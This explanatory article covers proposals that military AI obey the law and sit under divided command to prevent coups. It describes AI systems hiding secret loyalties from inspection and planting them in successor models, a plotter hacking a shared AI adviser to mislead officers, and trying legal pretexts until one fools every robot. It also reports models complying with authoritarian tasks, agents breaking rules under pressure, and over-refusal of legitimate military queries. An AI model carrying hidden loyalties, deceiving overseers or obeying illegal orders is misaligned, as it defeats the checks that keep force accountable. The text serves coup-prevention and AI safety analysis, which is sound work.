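# Distributed, law-following control of military AI as a safeguard against coups

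## Why coups need soldiers, and what automated forces would change

Distributed, law-following control of military AI is a proposed safeguard against coups. AI that operates weapons should obey the law, and so refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and no individual should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar proposed both rules in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a long report published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. They worry that armies of machines would not refuse to take part in a coup, as the people who have so far made up armies can.

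A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, using force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, which many scholars call a self-coup, the person seizing power already heads the government and wants to get rid of the legislature, courts or elections that check their power.

### How few soldiers it takes, and how many must stand aside

According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very few soldiers. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba. Sixty deposed Christophe Soglo in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

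A coup by ten soldiers can succeed only if nearly everyone else with a gun stays put. They may do so because they fear bloodshed, sympathize with the plotters, or don't know what is happening until it is over, because a few key commanders have been threatened, or out of inertia. Each officer's choice also depends heavily on what he or she expects the others to do. Officers gain little by fighting a coup they think has already won, and they have good reason not to join one they think will fail. Plotters therefore try hard to make their success look inevitable. In a mature democracy, these expectations protect the government, because soldiers are loyal to its institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so hardly anyone attempts a coup.

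A coup leader needs a few units to act and the rest of the army to do nothing. A sitting president who attempts a coup has an advantage, because the orders come down the normal chain of command. To refuse, the soldier at the bottom has to decide, quickly and at some personal risk, that these are not normal orders.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korean soldiers had to make that decision on the night of 3 December 2024. At 10:23 p.m. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the country's first since 1980, according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law when parliament demands it, and the opposition controlled parliament, but a vote needed 150 members in the chamber. Lawmakers tried to get in and vote before soldiers could carry out orders to remove them.

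When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, all eight justices found that he had sent troops to the National Assembly and told the Army Special Warfare Command and others to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before a quorum formed (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). Yoon also called the national police chief six times, and police sealed off the building. The defence minister told the counterintelligence command to trace 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and party leaders. More soldiers went to the National Election Commission to inspect its computers. Lee Jin-woo, a general in the Capital Defense Command, recalled Yoon suggesting that four soldiers carry out each lawmaker (*Yoon gave specific orders for martial law arrests, says army commander*, The Korea Times, 2024).

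Some officers refused outright, and many more people stalled. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, names many of them. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the special forces' helicopters needed to cross Seoul, refused it three times, starting at 10:46 p.m., because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of parliament but told his troops to wait short of the bridge to the island where it stands. Seven legal officers at the counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps advised that the declaration was unconstitutional. The corps sent no troops, though other units did.

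Other soldiers stopped to eat instant noodles at a convenience store on their way to seize the servers, The Korea Times (2024) reported, and they removed nothing. A commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and ordered his troops to avoid contact with civilians, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). Vague orders made this kind of resistance easier. Field commanders were told things like "occupy the National Assembly" without any rules of engagement, which left them room to do very little.

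The delays mattered because the margins were small. The helicopters came about 40 minutes late, arriving at 11:40 p.m. by Won's account and around midnight according to Inquirer's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. The number of lawmakers present also passed 150 around midnight. Soldiers broke into the main building at 12:38 a.m. and had more than twenty minutes inside before the vote, which came shortly after one, but they did not clear the chamber. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) recounts that all 190 members present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon gave way before dawn.

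*Who do the soldiers stand for?*, an opinion piece in Asia News Network, argues that the attempt would have worked with prompter soldiers. Parliament could not have voted if the helicopters had arrived on time, Cho's troops had crossed the bridge and the special forces had moved quickly. The Constitutional Court came close to the same view, holding that the quick vote was possible only because of public resistance and the passive way soldiers and police carried out their duties. Those two causes are hard to separate. The colonel's 40-minute delay would not have mattered if the lawmakers had stayed at home, and it is easier for soldiers to stall in front of a crowd that is livestreaming. The vote alone would not have been enough either. According to *Testing Democratic Resilience*, a president ignored a similar resolution in 1952.

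The generals mostly tried to comply, and the people who balked were largely colonels and those under them. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, said he received the order to drag lawmakers out and did not relay it, as OPB's *After trying to impose martial law* (2024) reported. But one of his brigade commanders later testified that Kwak phoned him between 12:50 and 1:00 a.m. and passed on that instruction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. By Won's account, the police chief did not carry out the arrests, yet the Constitutional Court removed him from office a year later for sending officers to block the lawmakers, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025).

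Yoon disputes the whole account. JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reported that he told the Constitutional Court he gave no order to remove lawmakers. He also maintains that the decree was a legitimate use of presidential authority. But in February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The verdict on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026).

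Chun In-bum, a retired special forces commander, told American public radio that whoever planned the operation had failed to realise the troops were "democratically trained citizen soldiers, not zombies." Military AI could supply forces that obey orders without question.

### What changes when machines replace soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can also run robots able to do everything a soldier does. Nothing close to that existed in April 2025, though the three researchers who wrote it noted that many people in the field thought it plausible within five or ten years. The danger they describe does not depend on how many companies lead the field or on whether the state is a democracy. Nor does it require developers to solve alignment,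 the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals they intend. Their analysis of remedies focuses on democracies, though they expected many of the principles to apply elsewhere.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader, or a very small group, above the law and institutions. It has a secret loyalty if someone has designed it to covertly serve a person other than its apparent principal, while it appears to serve the state as normal. Davidson and his co-authors add a third danger, that a handful of people could get exclusive use of the most capable systems and so be able to plan, hack or design weapons far better than anyone who might stop them.

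The researchers agree that no legislature would knowingly buy an army that answers to one person, and they expect military AI to attract a great deal of scrutiny. They argue that such an army could still come about through steps that seem legitimate. A head of state is often commander-in-chief already, so requiring the robots to obey the president sounds like a restatement of existing law. Rival powers will be automating too, so an officer who wants to wait for better safeguards has to explain why a coup is a greater risk than losing the next war. In a real crisis that officer would probably lose the argument, because the enemy is visible and a coup by robots sounds theoretical.

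In one hypothetical scenario, tension with a rival is rising, the head of state insists that new military robots obey presidential orders, and officials are in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the contract was signed.

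Military AI in 2025 followed instructions and left its human operators to judge whether they were legal. This is tolerable while there are many operators and each controls little. It becomes dangerous if one operator controls an automated brigade and can use it without another officer's approval.

The evidence for all this is thin because it concerns armies that don't yet exist. The scenarios are illustrations, and the claims about pressure and haste rest mostly on reasoning about incentives. The historical evidence is stronger, and it supports the worrying conclusion that a plotter would not need the whole army to be automated. A few battalions have been enough in past coups when other units stayed out, and Forethought adds that control over other automated units could be used to keep them from intervening. However, a partly automated army still has human units that someone must keep in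 barracks, so automation would reduce a plotter's need for cooperation long before eliminating it.

### Four routes to a coup

The researchers describe four ways to take power with military AI. The simplest is through a flawed command structure, in which the state's own AI systems openly obey one person, who orders them to carry out a coup. This would resemble President Yoon's 2024 attempt to impose martial law in South Korea, but without human officers who could refuse his orders.

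Someone outside the chain of command, most likely the head of a leading AI company, could attempt a coup by building secret loyalties into military AI. The process would begin years before any weapon was involved. The chief executive would replace staff with obedient AI systems and have them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would do the same to its successor, until these systems were designing or running military robots. Even careful inspection by the armed forces might miss the loyalty, because the AI would be trying to hide it and the military's tools might be weaker than the company's.

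Someone with a large lead in cyber capabilities could stage a coup without relying on a bad command structure or a hidden loyalty. They could break into many military systems at once, disable some and use the rest. Doing this to a whole army would be far-fetched if every system had different flaws, but the researchers fear that one developer's AI will end up designing most of the systems in a rush, with the same software and the same flaws.

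The last route is to build a force in secret, which works even if the state's army has no autonomous weapons. Raising a private army today takes a long time and many workers, some of whom would reveal the plan. Automated research and factories may remove the need for those workers. A company head could do this, as could a president who abused procurement rules to assemble a personal guard.

### Which routes the two rules address

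The rule on control addresses the first route, a flawed command structure. Forethought calls for command structures in which "no single individual can control enough military AI systems to stage a coup." An order would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. This would not stop a hacker, a company head who secretly controls the machines, or the owner of a private drone factory, because none of them uses the official chain of command. For those routes, Forethought proposes other rules, including buying military AI from several independent suppliers, using AI to harden critical systems against attack, and putting weapons research under government oversight.

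Law-following is meant to help in all four cases. A law-following robot refuses the president's illegal order, and law-following AI elsewhere refuses to carry out the break-in or build the unlawful arsenal. Secret loyalties are harder to handle because a secretly loyal system only pretends to follow the law, so the AI asked to plant the loyalty has to refuse first. The researchers point out that planting one may not be illegal, and they want a separate ban on it.

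The rule on control forbids only one person's command of enough military AI to stage a coup. A captain could still have a platoon of robots, and a general could direct many such platoons through human subordinates. The rule does not specify how much is enough. In Ghana, ten soldiers were enough because the rest of the army let them act.

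## Military AI that refuses illegal orders

Requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders would extend soldiers' existing duty to machines. In the United States that duty is narrow. Service members must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that orders are lawful. They must refuse an order only if they know it is unlawful or if it is "manifestly unlawful". A podcast from Lawfare, a national security law publication, described a manifestly unlawful order as one that any person of ordinary sense would know can't be right. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same test for criminal responsibility, according to ABC News (2025). Subordinates are liable if they knew an act was unlawful, or should have known because it was obvious.

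Unless an order is obviously criminal, soldiers have little guidance on whether it is unlawful. According to an article in Lawfare, neither the Uniform Code of Military Justice nor the manual for courts-martial precisely defines an unlawful order, and no criminal penalty backs the duty to disobey one. Fidell, Fissell and Cave (2025) warn in *Sourcebook* that refusing an order can bring heavy penalties and damage a career. A soldier who doubts an order can ask a military lawyer, but according to an expert in ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?*, a soldier who then disobeys has to wait and see what happens.

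Even talking about the duty to refuse unlawful orders can be risky. In November 2025, a group of senators and representatives, all military or intelligence veterans, released a video about refusing such orders. The president accused them of sedition, and the Defense Department announced an investigation of one senator, according to POGO's *Refusing Unlawful Orders*.

Ghiotto (2025) argues that American troops lack the tools to judge whether a presidential order to kill a political rival or seize the government is lawful. The president could claim constitutional authority or power delegated by Congress, and either claim would make the order look lawful. A machine with only the ordinary soldier's legal duty might therefore join a coup if the order came with a plausible legal justification. Vague instructions, crowds and their own reluctance also held back the soldiers in Seoul. Machines might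 have none of that reluctance, so they would need a stronger legal duty than human soldiers have.

### The refusal rule and a ban on use at home

Forethought wants developers to write a model spec, a document that states how an AI system should behave, and then train the system to follow it. Under this spec, AI that pilots autonomous weapons would comply with applicable laws and "robustly refuse orders to break them". It would sometimes have to refuse even when a military leader insisted that the order was legal.

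Even if everyone involved means well, the spec might not cover some situation, or the training might not instil it properly. A model might also follow the spec in ordinary use but break it when someone is determined to trick the model, which is still a problem with AI generally. Davidson and his co-authors therefore strongly emphasise red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Many independent groups should try a very wide range of scenarios before anyone deploys the weapons. The groups should be independent because a defence ministry that tests its own robots may not think to test what they do if the minister is plotting a coup.

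A more speculative proposal is to ban AI weapons from ever firing on citizens at home. Fully autonomous weapons could operate abroad, but at home they could be used only against foreign invaders or other AI systems. Only human soldiers could respond to an uprising against the government.

The ban requires much less legal judgment, because a robot can tell that it is in its own capital without interpreting emergency powers. The ban would also make a would-be dictator depend on human soldiers again, at least for shooting people. But a coup may not require any shooting. Yoon's plan was for soldiers to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and robots could do that, or block the doors, without firing. A president could also claim that protesters were foreign agents. Forethought concedes that both the ban and the general duty to obey the law could have dangerous edge cases.

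### An order to close the legislature

Suppose a statute lets the president "secure public buildings" in an emergency. The president declares an emergency and orders an automated unit to surround the legislature and let nobody in. Within an hour, a court rules that the order is illegal. The defence ministry's lawyers reply that the court has no jurisdiction over emergency measures. The unit, which its developers trained to obey the law, is already on its way to the legislature.

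Forethought considers three ways to train AI for unclear cases, and sees a danger in each. One is to have the system infer what a rule's writers intended. The legislators who passed the emergency statute surely didn't mean to let a president lock them out, so the unit would stop. But the unit also has a model spec, written by someone else. If the spec's writers privately hoped that the robots would side with the president in a crisis, a system trained to follow their intent might do so, even though no other reader could find that intention in the text. This gives far too much power to whoever writes the spec.

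Developers could instead train the system to predict how a recognised committee would rule. Courts are the obvious choice, and in this example a court has already ruled, so the unit would turn round. Usually the system would have to predict the ruling, because courts are slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on Yoon's conduct four months after the soldiers had withdrawn.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues find it intuitively appealing for an AI to judge whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule, because this ties the AI to a human source of authority. They would not let the AI conclude that an act is legal because someone could bribe the judges, hide the evidence or get a pardon. They also note that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court, which makes rulings on them hard to predict.

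An army that deferred completely to a court would let the court stage a coup. If a supreme court announced that it was taking over the legislature and the executive, human soldiers would probably ignore it. Forethought suggests having the AI predict what the judges would say if they were of sound mind and acting in good faith, but admits that this standard is less well defined than deferring to actual rulings. It also returns much of the decision to the AI, which has to work out whether the actual judges meet that description.

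The remaining option is for the system to decide for itself which readings of the text are reasonable. The statute allows the president to secure public buildings, and the legislature is a public building, so a system that read the statute literally would carry on. Developers could train the system to reject such loopholes, but it isn't always easy to tell a clever legal argument from a loophole. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that a system relying on its own judgment might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order.

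Forethought doesn't recommend a particular set of principles. Its firmest advice is to put an enormous amount of effort and computing power into looking for edge cases, including absurd ones, and to choose the principles that fail catastrophically least often. A simple fix for the unit on the road is to have it stay put when the court and the ministry disagree, so that the legislature stays open while the lawyers argue. But staying put isn't always safe. If an armed mob were storming the building and the unit had orders to protect it, a plotter could stop the unit from defending it by finding one official to dispute those orders.

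### Which laws, how much doubt, and who answers for it

O'Keefe and his co-authors, who are legal scholars, want AI agents of all kinds, not just weapons, to be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. They are especially concerned with agents that do government work. They warn against "AI henchmen", which break the law for their bosses whenever they expect to get away with it. The threat of prison and lawsuits can deter a human official from breaking the law. An AI system has no such fear, so replacing the official with one removes this deterrent, and developers would have to build in some respect for the law to make up for it.

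Replacing an official with AI can also remove the person whom a victim would sue. O'Keefe and his colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI warden did this, the prisoner might have no remedy, because the statute applies only to a "person" and the state itself may be immune. O'Keefe and his colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them any rights. They don't want to rely on punishment afterwards, because an AI agent can't be imprisoned. For high-stakes work such as government, they favour requiring anyone who wants to deploy an agent to show first that it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the same case for a wider audience.

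The scholars care most that AI agents obey the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They don't insist on obedience to every law, and they treat murder as more important than jaywalking. They also don't say that an agent must refuse every act that might be illegal, since the law is often uncertain and nobody expects people to comply perfectly. They leave open how much legal risk an agent may take. For military AI, the answer could vary with the target. A unit might need to be nearly certain that an act is legal before using force against a legislature, a court or an election commission, but much less certain before driving a supply truck through a disputed permit zone.

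Nobody has yet turned this idea into a specification an army could use. More than forty scholars discussed the research agenda at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to record a consensus.

### What AI models refuse

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models refuse to break rules or to help someone gain power. None put a model in a military chain of command, where a coup plotter may already be the lawful commander and can choose how much to tell the model.

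In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Hall tested five then-current models on 138 authoritarian scenarios, including building systems for mass surveillance, spreading disinformation and targeting a company's critics. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to routine edits of software with an obviously authoritarian purpose. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

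When the purpose was visible only in the code, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. In a rare exception, Claude declined to improve software for finding and disrupting political dissidents.

This is probably the most worrying result for military AI, because orders in a coup can also look like routine tasks. Colonel Kim held up the helicopters in Seoul because nobody would explain the flight. A plotter with an automated force could tell one unit to move to a set of coordinates, another to close a road and a third to jam a radio frequency, without ordering any of them to close the legislature. A refusal rule can't do much about this unless the system can determine the purpose of the whole operation, or stops when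 it can't.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. When the user wanted to gain power at someone else's expense, the models refused 23.6% of the time on average. Refusals rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The requests never specified illegal means, so a model could often help by giving lawful advice, and even partial help counted as compliance. The scenarios covered areas such as government and diplomacy but had no military category.

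Pressure from a boss can also lead AI agents to break rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports on twelve AI agents with incentives to violate regulations. Their compliance rates differed by as much as 46 percentage points under identical conditions, and managers' demands caused large compliance failures across the group. Putting the rule in an agent's standing instructions wasn't enough to make it comply. Stating the penalty could backfire, because some agents weighed the fine against the benefit of breaking the rule.

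Agents sometimes break rules without being pressured to. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents with neutral instructions obeyed websites' bans on automated data collection less than 5% of the time. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested compliance with EU law on harmless-looking requests and found that larger models were no more law-abiding. Supplying the text of the regulation helped but didn't guarantee compliance. These violations are minor compared with a coup, and a model that commits them might still refuse to take part in one. But the results suggest that obeying the law in general is a different skill from refusing requests that sound harmful, and models seem much better at refusing such requests.

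### Legal preparations and legal pretexts

Much of the preparation for a coup is legal. A president can promote loyal officers, buy more robots and station them near the capital. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse looks just like ordinary activity, such as lobbying, and that an AI system may not recognise it within a single session. It proposes keeping logs and reviewing them later, alongside information about each user's role and duties, and banning some dangerous acts even where they are legal. A coup is illegal by definition, so at some point it requires an illegal order, which a law-following unit should refuse. This works only if the legal preparations haven't already replaced that unit with one more willing to obey.

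Human officers can draw on professional ethics as well as the law. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) describes a professional code that requires officers to obey lawful orders, to keep the military under civilian control, and to disobey unethical ones, to stop civilians from misusing it. An officer given a lawful but unethical order can't do both. Law-following AI avoids this contradiction by leaving out the ethics, which makes its behaviour easier to predict but gives it no basis for refusing a sinister order that is legal.

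Leaders can also make an illegal order look legal, and Forethought expects them to use AI to help with the legal arguments. A military AI system could be harder to fool than a private, since it might read every relevant statute in seconds and has no career to protect. But there may be thousands of copies of it, whereas the plotters in Seoul had to deal with many officers who each made their own decision. If every robot runs the same model, a plotter with a private copy can try arguments until one works and then use it on the whole force, so red teams try to find that argument first.

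In the United States, the pretext might even have official force, because the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and his colleagues ask whether Congress could require the executive to use AI that sometimes refuses to follow those interpretations, and leave the question open. They also worry that a single judge could change how every law-following system behaves, and suggest sending such disputes to a randomly chosen panel of judges.

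### When the law itself changes

A leader who controls the legislature can make the next step of a power grab legal. AI could make this easier. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law as well as being subject to it, and thinks this could make legal doctrine more centralised and more malleable. O'Keefe and his co-authors defend obedience to the law partly on the grounds that democratically enacted laws are legitimate, but this argument weakens as a country becomes less democratic. Where the ruler writes the laws, an army of law-following robots would enforce them more reliably than conscripts would.

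Current models show signs of this problem. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking about a volunteer who leaves water in the desert for refugees, which a new law has made a crime. The volunteer wants to disable a truck's GPS transponder, and the model refuses to help. A newsletter post on the research, Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026), describes a follow-up in which models were also reluctant to help people evade authoritarian measures like those in Hall's scenarios. The post argues that models defer too much to authority, whatever its source.

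A model's refusals can also reflect one regime's priorities. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China. They were also reluctant to help people organise, even for peaceful pro-government rallies. The study can't show that regulation caused this, but a military buying a model that can refuse orders would still want to know whose priorities its refusals reflect.

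The refusal rule is therefore better suited to stopping a leader who breaks the law in one night, as Yoon did, than one who rewrites the law over ten years.

### Overruling commanders, and refusing at the wrong moment

Generals and elected leaders can reasonably object that voters chose the president, but not the AI or the company that wrote its model spec. Hall gives a version of this argument, that private companies shouldn't dictate to an elected government which requests are acceptable. The same argument was at the centre of Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon in early 2026.

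In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) use the example of the My Lai massacre of 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to help villagers and told his crew to shoot if the soldiers fired on them. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone in Thompson's place. If it only follows narrow instructions, it is a tool. If it warns the soldiers and they can ignore it, it is a coach. If it threatens to shoot them, it is an enforcer, and the humans lose much of their freedom to decide. Probasco and Jang don't recommend giving drones that power, but they want commanders to consider how such systems would affect their troops' independent judgment.

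Under Forethought's rule, a robot would refuse an illegal order but would not stop others from carrying it out, so the commander could still try to find human soldiers to do it. Once there are hardly any human soldiers left, however, a refusal becomes close to a veto. People who worry about coups will see that as the rule's purpose, while a president facing a real emergency may see it as mutiny by a contractor's software.

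Some refusals will be mistakes. FitzGerald and Bates (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, report that models refuse many legitimate military queries. In combat, a mistaken refusal could leave soldiers without covering fire. It would also give commanders a defensible reason to remove the safeguards. Forethought warns that overly cautious rules are harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeker to remove.

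Stricter legal checks on military AI at home than abroad may limit the damage from delays. Most orders too urgent for legal review concern a foreign enemy, while an order to surround the legislature would be carried out in the country's own capital, where an hour's delay will usually do less harm. A civil war would be the hard case, because urgent orders and suspicious ones would involve the same places.

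## Dividing command so that no one controls enough force

Under the refusal rule, the machine is the last check on an illegal order. Forethought's other rule divides command, so that a plotter would need other people's help even if every machine obeyed. Forethought sketches two ways to do this.

One design could be called small-unit command. Each junior officer directs a small group of weapons, and nobody can direct them without going through that officer. A general who wants to move a thousand robots has to go through dozens of people, as generals do now. In the other design, which could be called joint approval, a large group of machines acts as a single force but takes on a new aim only if several people agree, and bigger changes need more of them. Shifting the force along a front might take one signature, while turning it from the border towards the capital might take five. A court might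 also hold a veto.

Small-unit command keeps people like the colonels who obstructed Yoon, but gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive. Joint approval lets the machines fight as a single force, but someone has to define which changes of aim are big enough to require it. A plotter could stay below that threshold by moving the force ten miles for an exercise, then another ten, so the rule would have to be based on where the force ends up as well as the size of each move.

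### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a coup needs 200 of an army's 1,000 machines. Under small-unit command, 50 officers control 20 machines each, so any ten willing officers are enough. Under joint approval, all 1,000 machines obey if three of five officials agree. Assume each person agrees to the plot with probability p, independently of the others.

The chance that at least m of n people agree is the sum, for every k from m to n, of C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The results are roughly these:

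| Chance that each person agrees | At least 10 of 50 officers agree | At least 3 of 5 officials agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

Small-unit command is the safer design when p is 0.05 but much less safe than the alternative when p is 0.3. The ranking reverses because the plotter needs only a fifth of the officers but three-fifths of the officials. In a group of 50 officers, the share who agree is usually close to p. When p is 0.05, the plotter can expect two or three officers and is very unlikely to get the ten needed. When p is 0.3, the plotter can expect fifteen. The share varies more in a group of five officials, so three can be disloyal even when most such people are loyal, but the plotter still needs that majority. The two designs are equally safe when p is a little under 0.08.

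Small-unit command therefore works best in countries where officers are overwhelmingly loyal, which are also the countries with the least to fear from a coup. But p, the probability that a person agrees to join a coup, may differ between officials and junior officers. In Seoul, colonels were more likely to balk than generals. If p is 0.3 for officials and 0.05 for junior officers, the chance that enough people agree is 0.0002 under small-unit command, compared with 0.16 when officials hold control. In other countries junior officers have been the danger, as in Ghana, where a flight lieutenant, Jerry Rawlings, led the 1981 coup.

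An army could also use both designs, with junior officers holding the units and a committee approving any large movement near the capital. A plotter would then need ten officers and three officials. On the same assumptions, the plotter's chance of getting both groups is about two in ten million when p is 0.05, but about 0.16 when p is 0.3, because at that level needing the officers adds almost no protection.

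### Officers watch each other

Those figures assume that people decide independently, and in a coup they don't. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson drew on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how plotters make success look certain. They seize radio stations and announce a victory just modest enough to be credible. They may also gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait for someone to object. If nobody does, each commander has new evidence that the others support the coup.

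A small change to the worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that on nine nights out of ten the plot looks doomed, and each officer has about a 0.02 probability of joining. On the tenth night it looks likely to succeed, and the probability is 0.3. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of getting ten officers rises from 0.0002 to nearly 0.1, almost all of it from the tenth night. For the five officials, the chance rises from 0.001 to about 0.016. Both designs become less safe, but the risk grows by a much larger factor under small-unit command because its safety came from many officers deciding separately.

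It would help if officials had to approve an order separately, before learning what their colleagues had answered, and if officers could quickly find out that others had refused. AI could also make the problem worse, because officers who take their advice from the same model may all act in much the same way. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with access to the best hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

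### Several suppliers and an off-switch

The robots are even less independent than the officers. Suppose a military robot has a 1% chance of wrongly obeying a cleverly worded illegal order. If a thousand robots erred independently, about ten would obey, far too few for a coup. But if they all run copies of one model, an order that fools one will probably fool the rest, so the plotter has something like a 1% chance of getting all thousand to obey, about the same as for a single robot.

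Forethought wants several providers, both of the weapons and of the AI they run on. Five robot manufacturers that all license the same model, or use it to design their weapons, would still share its flaws and any secret loyalty in it. The suppliers also need to be of similar quality. If one AI company gets far ahead, its rivals may not be able to build competitive systems or find secret loyalties hidden in its models.

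Splitting the order between suppliers isn't enough to prevent a coup, and it can increase the risk. In the worked example, five suppliers with 200 machines each would all have just enough for a coup. If each had an independent 5% chance of harbouring a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one did would be 23%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. This assumes that the other 800 machines wouldn't intervene, and splitting the order helps if they would fight the coup.

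Davidson's suggestion to Filan avoids this problem by putting two companies' systems on the same robot. For example, OpenAI's system might control the robot, while Anthropic's could shut it down. The two companies would train their models separately and have them audit each other for secret loyalties. If each system has the same 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.25%. Davidson thinks two separate companies would provide much of the benefit.

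Models from different companies may still fail in the same way, even if no one conspires, as all five in Hall's experiment did when only the code revealed a request's purpose. Two models would be a weak check on an order to close a road if neither could tell what the closure was for. A second system also adds another way for the robot to stop working during a battle.

Hard-coded off-switches, another of Forethought's suggestions, don't depend on the AI's judgement. People could stop the machines even if the model had a secret loyalty or someone had tricked it, provided the model couldn't interfere with the switch. The difficulty is deciding who gets one. If many people can each switch off the whole army, an enemy needs to bribe or threaten only one of them. A plotter who commands 200 machines and can switch off the other 800 doesn't need to command them too. Switches that each stop only some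 of the machines seem safer. For example, the speaker of a parliament might be able to stop any machine inside the parliament's grounds, but none at the border.

Military machines that stop in a constitutional crisis can still help a plotter. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to the coup's leader and the other 90% did nothing by default. Dividing control makes it harder for a plotter to assemble that 10%, but defeating one who does still requires someone else who is willing to resist.

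### What happened when rulers divided their forces

Rulers have long divided their armed forces, usually to protect themselves. They set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command, so that no general controls all the armed forces. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The main study of it is Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) describes how she compiled data on 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. The resulting dataset, set out in *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021), contains 375 security forces. De Bruin included cases where counterbalancing failed, whereas many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, and so couldn't show whether counterbalancing had saved them.

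Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. This could be because commanders of separate forces rarely meet and so find it hard to plot together, or because a presidential guard has reason to fight a coup, since the new regime may disband it. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) compared these explanations using sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the incentive to resist mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating. Military strength doesn't seem to explain the result, since it was only weakly correlated with either counterbalancing or coup success, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

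De Bruin's finding is a problem for both of Forethought's designs, which work mainly by making coordination harder. A robot has no stake in what happens to its unit under a new regime, and the refusal rule doesn't require it to stop anyone else. To get the benefit De Bruin found, a country would probably have to divide its machines between institutions whose human leaders would lose something in a coup, such as the army, a national police force and regional governments. Dividing them among fifty officers in one army would be a poor substitute, because those officers share an employer and a career ladder.

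Separate forces that will resist a coup have their own dangers. De Bruin found that counterbalancing didn't deter coup attempts, and that creating a new force was followed by a higher risk of an attempt in the next year. Resentment in the regular army may be the reason, but The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin couldn't rule out that leaders create new forces because they already expect a coup. New militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of an attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant association with it.

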